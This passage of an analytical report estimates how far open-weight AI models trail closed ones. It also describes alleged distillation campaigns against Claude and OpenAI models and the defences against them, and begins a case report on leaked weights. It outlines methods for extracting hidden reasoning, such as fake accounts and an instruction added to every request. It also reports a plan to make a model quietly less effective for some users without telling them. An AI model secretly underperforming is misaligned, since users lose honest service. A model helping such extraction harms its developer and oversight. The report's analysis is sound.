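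A release-day figure is also low because a new model usually passes a whole range of scores at once, and the lag is shortest for the highest score, which closed developers reached last. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and its K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025, so Moonshot was more than eight months behind at that score, but it was only about five months behind closed models at 151.6. A defender who fears a particular capability usually doesn't know where in that range it falls, and so can't tell which lag applies.

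Raschka puts the release-day lags of earlier models at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from the United States, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing their weights and nobody else had released comparable models, the lag in early December would have been about six months instead of three.

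yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used much the same method in June with the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's score for current models. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 had beaten every open-weight model before them. The lag was widest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and narrowest for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, at 2.2 months. The best open-weight model in June, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had the same score of 51.

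But GPT-5.4 was no longer the best closed model in June. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index. The 3.4-month lag therefore measures how recently closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, and the best closed model may already be considerably stronger.

### One closed model at a time

The SemiAnalysis study by Cloutier and colleagues instead divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. It uses different benchmarks for each era because developers improve on a benchmark until all the leading models score near the top. Within an era, it sets the best result on each benchmark to 100, scales the other models' results accordingly and takes an unweighted average. Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves.

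In the first era, Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open-weight models closed that gap in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. The second era began with o1-preview, and open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the third era, that of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, and call the pattern remarkably consistent. The figures support a decline better than they support halving. If the first catch-up is measured from 30 November 2022, the date in Epoch's table for GPT-3.5 Turbo, it took about 20 months. The three catch-up times are then 20, 8.5, and either 4.8 or six months. Half of 8.5 is 4.25, which is fairly close to 4.8 but not to six. The 4.8 figure also depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the start of the agent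 era. Cloutier and colleagues chose it because experts found it unusually reliable, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the study's own benchmarks, and open-weight models took longer to match it.

With only three eras, a choice like that can determine whether the trend looks regular. This kind of measurement also uses a fixed target. When the updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had already released o3, so outsiders had caught up with a model that was no longer at the frontier.

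### Public tests and private tests

Anyone can download a public benchmark and train on its questions or similar ones. A private benchmark keeps its questions or answers secret. Whether a benchmark is public or private affects the measured lag between open-weight and closed models more than almost anything else.

The most direct comparison covers nine public and eight private benchmarks. It uses about 110 threshold crossings of the kind described at the start of this section. In 2026, open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten on the private ones. However, developers reported some of the older scores themselves, several of the "private" benchmarks are only partly private, and few benchmarks had results for every important model. The researchers rejected a crossing if a missing model would probably have changed it. They used Claude Opus 4.7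 for most of those judgements and overruled it in some cases. Still, the lag was about four months longer on the private benchmarks, a difference large enough to remain despite a fair number of bad data points.

The most likely cause is training towards the public tests. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, which is one reason it gives for why its own four-month estimate of the lag may be too short. This training need not involve cheating. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and train the model on those. The model then improves more on the benchmark than on the work the benchmark is supposed to represent, so the measured lag is too short.

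Developers can also choose which results to publish. In July 2026, Moonshot reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A reader who saw only those results could easily conclude that the gap had nearly closed.

Hosting introduces an error in the opposite direction. People who run private benchmarks do not want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's own servers, so they often rent the open-weight model from another company that promises not to keep the data. That company may run the model with small faults that are hard to detect from outside. The model then scores below its real ability, so the measured lag is too long, mainly on private benchmarks.

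Two other errors can make the lag look too long. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and companies whose models take the ARC-AGI tests through an interface may see some of the questions. If either helped closed models, they passed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have. Testers also tend to run more closed models than open-weight ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model crosses a threshold early by luck.

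Closed developers also have a real advantage because they have more business customers, more feedback from daily use and probably more varied training data. Private tests may capture some of the resulting skill, but any benchmark favours tasks that are easy to mark, and open and closed developers alike train on such tasks. The lag on ordinary work could therefore be longer than even the private tests indicate. The evidence for this is thin, but Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own average.

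These considerations suggest that the public figure of four to six months is too short and the private figure of eight to ten may be somewhat too long. It is hard to be more exact because nobody has measured how much damage the hosting does.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60 per cent of the weight in its Intelligence Index to tests with private questions or held-back answers. Under this new version, version 5, the gap between the leading closed model and the leading open-weight model widened from three points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights. The best models available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed model well below the leaders, scored 36.

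It is tempting to treat the nine extra points as the price of secrecy, but the new version also changed the tasks. Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two and revised three others, and gave more weight to long pieces of work in which the model acts as an agent. The results on individual tests are also very uneven:

| Test in version 5 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model, including K3.1 Pro |
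|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (difficult academic questions) | 68% | 37% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks for agents) | 63% | 34% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics, private) | 72% | 45% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software, private) | 46% | 28% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

On another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, at 67 per cent. On FrontierCode, a private test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored above Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 25.7 per cent according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Open-weight models therefore do not fail on every private test, and they can outscore closed models from developers outside the top two.

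In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, argues that this unevenness is a reason not to average benchmarks at all, because an average can hide one test on which a model does dramatically worse. In February 2026 he suspected that the apparently small gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index had more to do with the index than with the models. He expected open-weight models to stay close only in coding, because there is a lot of public code and it is easy to check whether a program works.

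For a threshold window, the average lag matters less than the lag on the test that most resembles the feared capability. For example, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October 2026 on Epoch AI's combined measure of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a similar lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Both lags are longer than the four months on the general index.

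### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these studies measure from the date a closed model becomes public, but its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also estimate a 114-day delay for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming that it finished training in mid-February 2026 and counting the public release of Fable as the end of the delay. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge the problem, and Epoch adds that leading closed developers sometimes don't release their most capable models.

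If a closed developer holds a finished model for a time h_C before releasing it, its head start over the general public is L + h_C, where L is the release-day lag. With Kimi K3's release-day lag of 95 days and a delay of 114 days, the head start would be 209 days, or nearly seven months. The published lags therefore understate how long a leading company has a given capability before everyone else does.

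Whether defenders gain from the extra time depends on who can use the model before its release. If the developer keeps it for its own research, hospitals and software maintainers gain nothing, and the published lag is the right measure for them.

Open-weight developers also hold their models for a while before releasing them. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 October, eight days before Moonshot released the weights, and Moonshot must have had the model even earlier. If h_O is the delay between finishing training and releasing the weights, the closed developer's lead over the rival *company* is L + h_C − h_O. A threshold window closes when the rival finishes training, even if the public can't download the model yet.

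### Looking back and looking forward

When R1 matched o1-preview, researchers could measure a lag of 130 days and assign it to either of two dates. In the forward-looking view, the lag belongs to September 2024 and is how long o1-preview's lead would last. In the backward-looking view, it belongs to January 2025 and is the age of the frontier that R1 had just reached.

Defenders want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best model. Nobody can measure that lag until an open-weight model catches up. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index at 368, and the best open-weight model scored 337. These scores showed only that the lag at 368 would be longer than the time since Fable 5.2 came out.

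A researcher also can't solve this by averaging the lags that have already ended. Suppose a closed developer makes an advance that will take outsiders two years to copy. For those two years, the average excludes that advance because its lag hasn't ended, while easier scores that outsiders match in three months lower the average. The studies avoid this bias because they are meant only to describe the past, but anyone who uses their results as a forecast reintroduces it.

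Forecasts based on the backward-looking lag can be badly wrong. In early September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model on Epoch's index, so that lag was zero. A defender who relied on this figure would have expected outsiders to match the next closed model at once. OpenAI then released o1-preview, and open-weight models took between 4.3 and 8.5 months to catch up, depending on how the lag is measured.

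The next error may not favour the defenders, as that one happened to. An open-weight developer could find a cheaper training method, or a leading company could publish its own weights, and the lag at 368 could be shorter than any past average. Anyone who predicts that outsiders will match Fable 5.2 by a certain month has to assume that the conditions behind past lags will continue, including how much rivals can learn from closed models' outputs.

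### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The answer depends on the measure.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, average (Epoch AI) | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly up, within the error |
| Intelligence Index, on release day (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 2.2 and 3.4 months (April and June 2026) | Down |
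| Progress Index, on release day (Raschka) | 130 days (January 2025) | 64 days (November 2026) | Down |
| First closed model of an era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months (to May 2025) | 4.8 and 6 months (2026) | Down |
| Nine public benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 4 to 6 months (2026) | Up |
| Eight private benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 months (2026) | Up |

The steepest fall in the table is somewhat doubtful. It starts from DeepSeek V3, which yaroslavvb puts 9.8 months behind because Claude 3 Opus had the same score in March 2024. In the October 2025 edition of Epoch's index, V3 scores 132, which no closed model had reached before OpenAI's releases of 12 September 2024, so its lag there was only about three and a half months. yaroslavvb warns that today's difficult benchmarks rank the oldest models unreliably because they all score near the bottom, and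 something similar may have happened here. Another recalculation from June 2026, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, also found that the lag on Epoch's index diverged from the lag on a chart based on the Intelligence Index, which seemed to collapse at the end.

Raschka's series is more convincing, because the Progress Index is designed to compare models from different years. But the lag in that series rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to 130 days before falling to 95 and then 64, which is weak evidence of a lasting decline.

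Gaps measured in index points are even harder to interpret. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models six points behind GPT-5.5. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis had Kimi K3 three points behind Claude Fable 5. A new version of the index then raised the gap to 12 points in October. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, which would widen the gap to 19 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro still stood at 46. These figures can't be read as a single trend because Artificial Analysis changed its tests during this period, though the last increase came from a stronger closed model rather than new tests.

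On broad indices, the best open-weight models seem to be matching closed ones sooner than before, but their lag has probably grown since early 2025 on private tests. Both can be true if open-weight developers have become quicker at reproducing the skills that well-known benchmarks reward. In February 2026, Lambert judged that the gap was holding steady at about six months, and he thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. That still looks reasonable as a central estimate for general ability. He was surprised that the gap had not widened, given how much more the leading American companies can spend on research.

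A threshold window, however, ends as soon as one sufficiently capable open-weight model is released, so a central estimate of the lag can overstate how long the window will last. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about two months after the closed model it matches, at least on a broad index. Defenders who plan for six to nine months should expect to have less time in some cases.

### When the frontier fits on a home computer

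Most of the models in these comparisons are far too large for a personal computer. A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with 304 billion parameters takes up 167 gigabytes (Willison, 2026). At the same size per parameter, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1,500 gigabytes and a rack of specialised servers. The weights are public, but most people who want to use them must rent the hardware or pay a company that already runs the model.

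Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier AI within a year. This lag is longer than the one for open-weight models in general, because developers also have to fit the same performance into a much smaller model.

Small models have continued to improve since then. Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model" after comparing it with systems of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. With 27 billion parameters, it would take up roughly 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Willison's comment is one user's impression and doesn't measure the lag, but it gives no sign that the one-year lag has grown.

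Banning dangerous open-weight models from hosting sites and rented servers, as proposed, can keep a model from people who own only a home computer for as long as the model needs a rack of servers to run. If large open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months, and equally capable models small enough for a home computer trail by about twelve, the ban might delay those people's access by a further six months.

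## Distillation and replication: experiments and documented campaigns

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute (the use of specialised chips to build and run models) as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, and OpenAI's advantage over them was larger still. Yet Z.ai's models trail the frontier by months. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways such developers might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

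All three save compute, but that narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both learn to train the same model with half the compute, a leader with ten times the follower's compute still has a tenfold advantage.

### Inventing and copying

Small developers do invent new methods. DeepSeek devised a way for models to handle long texts with less compute, and a form of *reinforcement learning* that also needs less. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A developer with little compute can also risk trying an untested method, because a failed training run costs it less money.

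But testing methods also takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, save more compute as models get larger. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to find new methods first.

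Copying a method costs less than developing it, because researchers talk, change jobs and reconstruct methods from public hints, and the follower doesn't pay for the leader's failed experiments. However, leaders can copy too, most easily from developers that publish their models. Even a follower that learnt the whole method on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, while the leader kept developing its next one. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they cannot simply copy what works.

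Only distillation clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho finds it the most convincing of the three explanations.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants to improve its own model, the *student*, at mathematics, and can query a stronger model, the *teacher*. The developer sends the teacher several hundred thousand problems. It checks the answers against known solutions, or has another model score them, and discards the bad ones. It then fine-tunes the student on the answers that remain.

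Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During fine-tuning, the student receives a prompt x and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and it assigns a probability p to each possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer and the sum covers the whole answer. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. Once the probability has risen to 0.9, it adds only 0.1. After enough examples, the student writes much as the teacher would, to some extent even on new problems.

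Distillation in its original sense trains a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, so the student also learns which other tokens were likely. A rival who uses a closed model through its interface normally gets only the finished text. That text is most useful for training when it includes the teacher's reasoning, because a student learns little about how to solve a hard problem from the answer alone. Closed developers therefore hide much of their models' reasoning, and rivals try to extract it.

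A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts at problems, and training then makes the better attempts more likely. Alibaba compared this method with copying the teacher's answers, using its own Qwen3 models. A student that only copied answers scored 55.0 per cent on a mathematics competition, while one that learnt from assessments of its own attempts scored 74.4 per cent, using about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning took.

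### What students keep

In a large distillation experiment, DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to train models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family. The training data consisted of about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI reports the distilled models' scores on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

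| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached about nine-tenths of R1's AIME score. The smallest reached little more than a third, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. R1 has many more parameters than the largest student but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the two models do a similar amount of computation per token.

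Ho estimates that distillation saved several times the compute of pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from general text) for a given GPQA score, and several orders of magnitude for a given MATH score. This difference suggests that the saving depends heavily on the skill. A developer who wants a bounded service for solving mathematics problems can save much more than one who wants a general model.

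The evidence on general models is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute needed to develop a general model severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

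These experiments provide little evidence about agents, because mathematics and science questions have short answers that are easy to check, whereas an agent has to recover from its own mistakes over many steps. Ho cites Lambert's argument that reasoning across many environments usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. A follower therefore still has to build the practice environments and pay for that training.

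### From compute to months

A rough calculation turns these savings into a lag. Suppose the frontier's effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor g each year, the leader has G times the follower's compute, and distillation gives the follower an efficiency gain E that the leader doesn't share. The lag in months is then

L = 12 × log(G/E) / log(g)

If g and G are both 10, the follower is 12 months behind without distillation and 6.3 months behind with a threefold gain from distillation. The second figure is close to the best single estimate from the benchmark studies, but the match is not evidence that the model is right, because the growth rate is a round number chosen for illustration. The example does show how a developer with a tenth of the compute can stay only months behind. If frontier compute grows tenfold in a year, the follower reaches today's frontier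 level a year later, even without any special advantage.

### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but in February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on Claude's outputs (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it was accusing at least seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

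The table gives some of Anthropic's counts. An exchange is a prompt and its answer. The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure that Ho takes from Lambert.

| Accused developer | Period | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Before February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Before February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
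| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1,510 billion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 billion |
| Z.ai | June to July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |

Anthropic says the developers bought access from resellers who run thousands of fake accounts and mix distillation prompts with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. The company recognises a campaign when coordinated accounts send slight variations of a harmless-looking prompt tens of thousands of times. It linked accounts to particular developers using IP addresses and other technical data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff.

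DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, while MiniMax allegedly concentrated on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this is accurate, a follower can start learning from a new closed model almost as soon as it comes out.

Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning. It allegedly used Claude to help build its training systems too, so some of its 151 million exchanges may have been engineering work rather than training data. Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's, which would have given it realistic tasks as well as good answers.

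OpenAI told the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek had consistently tried to distil frontier models, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code for this purpose.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, released on 30 September, describes a July campaign in which operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users in two days, and related prompts from over 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved worked for the same actor. According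 to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Google has also complained that distillation helps rivals catch up faster and more cheaply.

Few of the accused have replied in any detail. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked about an accusation Anthropic made in June. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

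### How much the campaigns explain

Outsiders have not been able to check the accusers' account records. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The accusations gained some support on 8 September 2026, when the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese developers of distillation. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI.

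It is even harder to show that stolen answers improved a particular model. One method is to look for words that two models use unusually often. Ho mentions such an analysis, which suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, but is unsure how much weight to give it. Ho has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learnt from DeepSeek's. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to confirm US accusations of distillation involving Kimi K3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

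Chinese developers' own publications are better evidence that they train on the outputs of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen2.5 model. In another, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce multilingual training material. These papers confirm the practice, but they don't describe anything like a covert campaign of millions of exchanges.

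The Straits Times also reports that, according to a US official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Based on Anthropic's own counts, distillation's contribution seems to vary by company. DeepSeek's first alleged campaign would have produced 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what went into the R1 students, so it can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. Alibaba's alleged campaign would have produced nearly 400 times as much as those students needed.

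In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert is sceptical of simple accounts of distillation's role. He describes synthetic data (training text that models write) as arguably the most useful day-to-day method for improving a model. A developer still has to work out how to collect it and use it at scale. This suggests that distillation shortens the lag, but that Chinese developers would be competent followers without it.

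### Blocking extraction

In October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* describes several of these measures. A classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, new accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier context, and users who keep trying face stricter limits. Anthropic also began charging for some blocked requests. It said the filters block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, and that it had turned away significant revenue from distillers.

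OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a comparable result for hidden reasoning. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0 per cent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

These are large improvements, but both companies measured their own defences, and a 99 per cent cut may still leave a rival with enough data. If the cut applied evenly, a campaign the size of the one alleged against Alibaba would still yield about 15 billion tokens, nearly four times what DeepSeek used for the R1 students. A campaign the size of the one alleged against Moonshot between May and July would yield 2.3 billion, which might be too little. CNN Chile also reports that Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely,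 and that it has yet to see a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around its defences.

Both companies mainly protect hidden reasoning, but customers still need to see the answers. A student model can learn from those answers, from summaries of the reasoning and from records of the teacher's tool use. OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that also work for hacking. A filter that blocks only dangerous requests would not prevent this.

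Rivals can also switch to distilling another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. They allegedly relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Nobody has verified this with public technical evidence. If it is true, OpenAI's success in stopping the July campaign was short-lived, and one company's defences do little to maintain rivals' lag while another strong model remains easier to query.

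Z.ai's conduct, as Anthropic describes it, fits this pattern. The company tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, found that the safeguards spoiled its attempts, and turned to an older Claude model and another developer's model. US government evaluators later judged the resulting GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It was still six to seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability. The defences may have weakened GLM-5.3, but they did not prevent its release.

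Anthropic has also tried to stop rivals from using Claude to help build competing models. In June 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the company's plan to make Fable 5 less effective at this work without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

The law has so far offered less protection. Distillation itself is not illegal, and the accusations mostly concern breaches of contract by customers who used false identities. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions over "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" that amount to theft of intellectual property. That month, Chinese officials told US officials that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments. When Reuters asked about distillation in November, the US Commerce Department pointed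 to earlier statements such as Bessent's.

It is too early to tell whether these measures have affected the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences, so Moonshot had probably collected much of the model's training data before the defences took effect.

### Withholding the model

If a developer withheld its model and followers lost a threefold gain from distillation as a result, the lag in the earlier calculation would grow from 6.3 months to 12. The true effect would probably be smaller, because rivals could still distil the developer's older models and those of other companies. Anthropic made this argument in a June letter, writing that distilling Claude could speed up China's progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from general release.

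Withholding a model does not stop others from replicating it, and AlphaFold 2 is the clearest example. Google DeepMind's system predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and it far outperformed its rivals in the CASP14 competition in late 2020. Outsiders could not query the system and knew its design only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which by Ho's estimate used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 per cent on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team worked without AlphaFold 2's full details, which DeepMind published on the same day that the team published its own.

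Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 used roughly a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. But OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, so o1 is a less clear example of independent replication than AlphaFold 2.

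In both cases, rivals learned from the announcement that the goal was achievable and roughly where to look. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once someone had done it. A developer could avoid this effect by keeping the result secret, but giving defenders a head start requires telling many of them what the new model can do, and that would be hard to keep from rivals for long.

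RoseTTAFold also shows the limits of replication. A ten-point shortfall in accuracy may matter little to a biologist who needs an approximate shape. But if a dangerous capability appears only at the highest level of performance, an imitation that falls slightly short does not end the threshold window. Defenders cannot count on this, because the next attempt may close the gap.

### Reasons the lag may change

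Ho guesses that the overall gap in compute has not changed much so far, which would explain why the lag has also been fairly steady. The compute gap could now widen. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. The US government announced further restrictions in November 2026. If G rose from 10 to 30 in the earlier calculation, the lag would grow from 6.3 months to 12 even with distillation. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

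Automated research could have a larger effect. A leading company can do research with more copies of better models, including models that nobody outside the company can use. In April 2026 Ho judged the benefit to be perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leader would then improve its methods faster than its rivals, and the gap in effective compute would grow each year even if both sides bought chips at the same rate.

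Open-weight developers may also stop publishing their best work. Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since mid-2024, and Meta, once the leading open-weight developer, has moved in the same direction. Withholding these models lengthens the lag for people who depend on downloads, but it does not extend the threshold window if the developer is outside the restricted group.

Other developments could narrow the gap. Chinese developers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China's own chip industry may eventually catch up, though Ho thinks this unlikely to make much difference within two or three years. A new method as important as reasoning models could again save followers a lot of compute at once. Developers can also become more or less open. Baidu, for example, had favoured closed models but published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1.

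## Case reports: leaked and stolen model weights

Distilling or replicating a closed model takes months of training, but someone who copies its weights has the original immediately. Weights have leaked at least twice after a company shared them with a limited group. In 2026 outsiders also gained access to a restricted model, but they did not obtain its weights.

### LLaMA

Meta introduced the language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered its weights to researchers it approved case by case. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that government officials and members of civil society could also get access. Recipients could fine-tune the model for their own purposes, which required a copy of the weights.

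About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link on the anonymous forum 4chan to a torrent, which lets users download a file directly from each other's computers. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone proposed adding it to Meta's own public code page. By 4 March, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, one user had the smallest version of the model running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, an amount available on a high-end gaming card.

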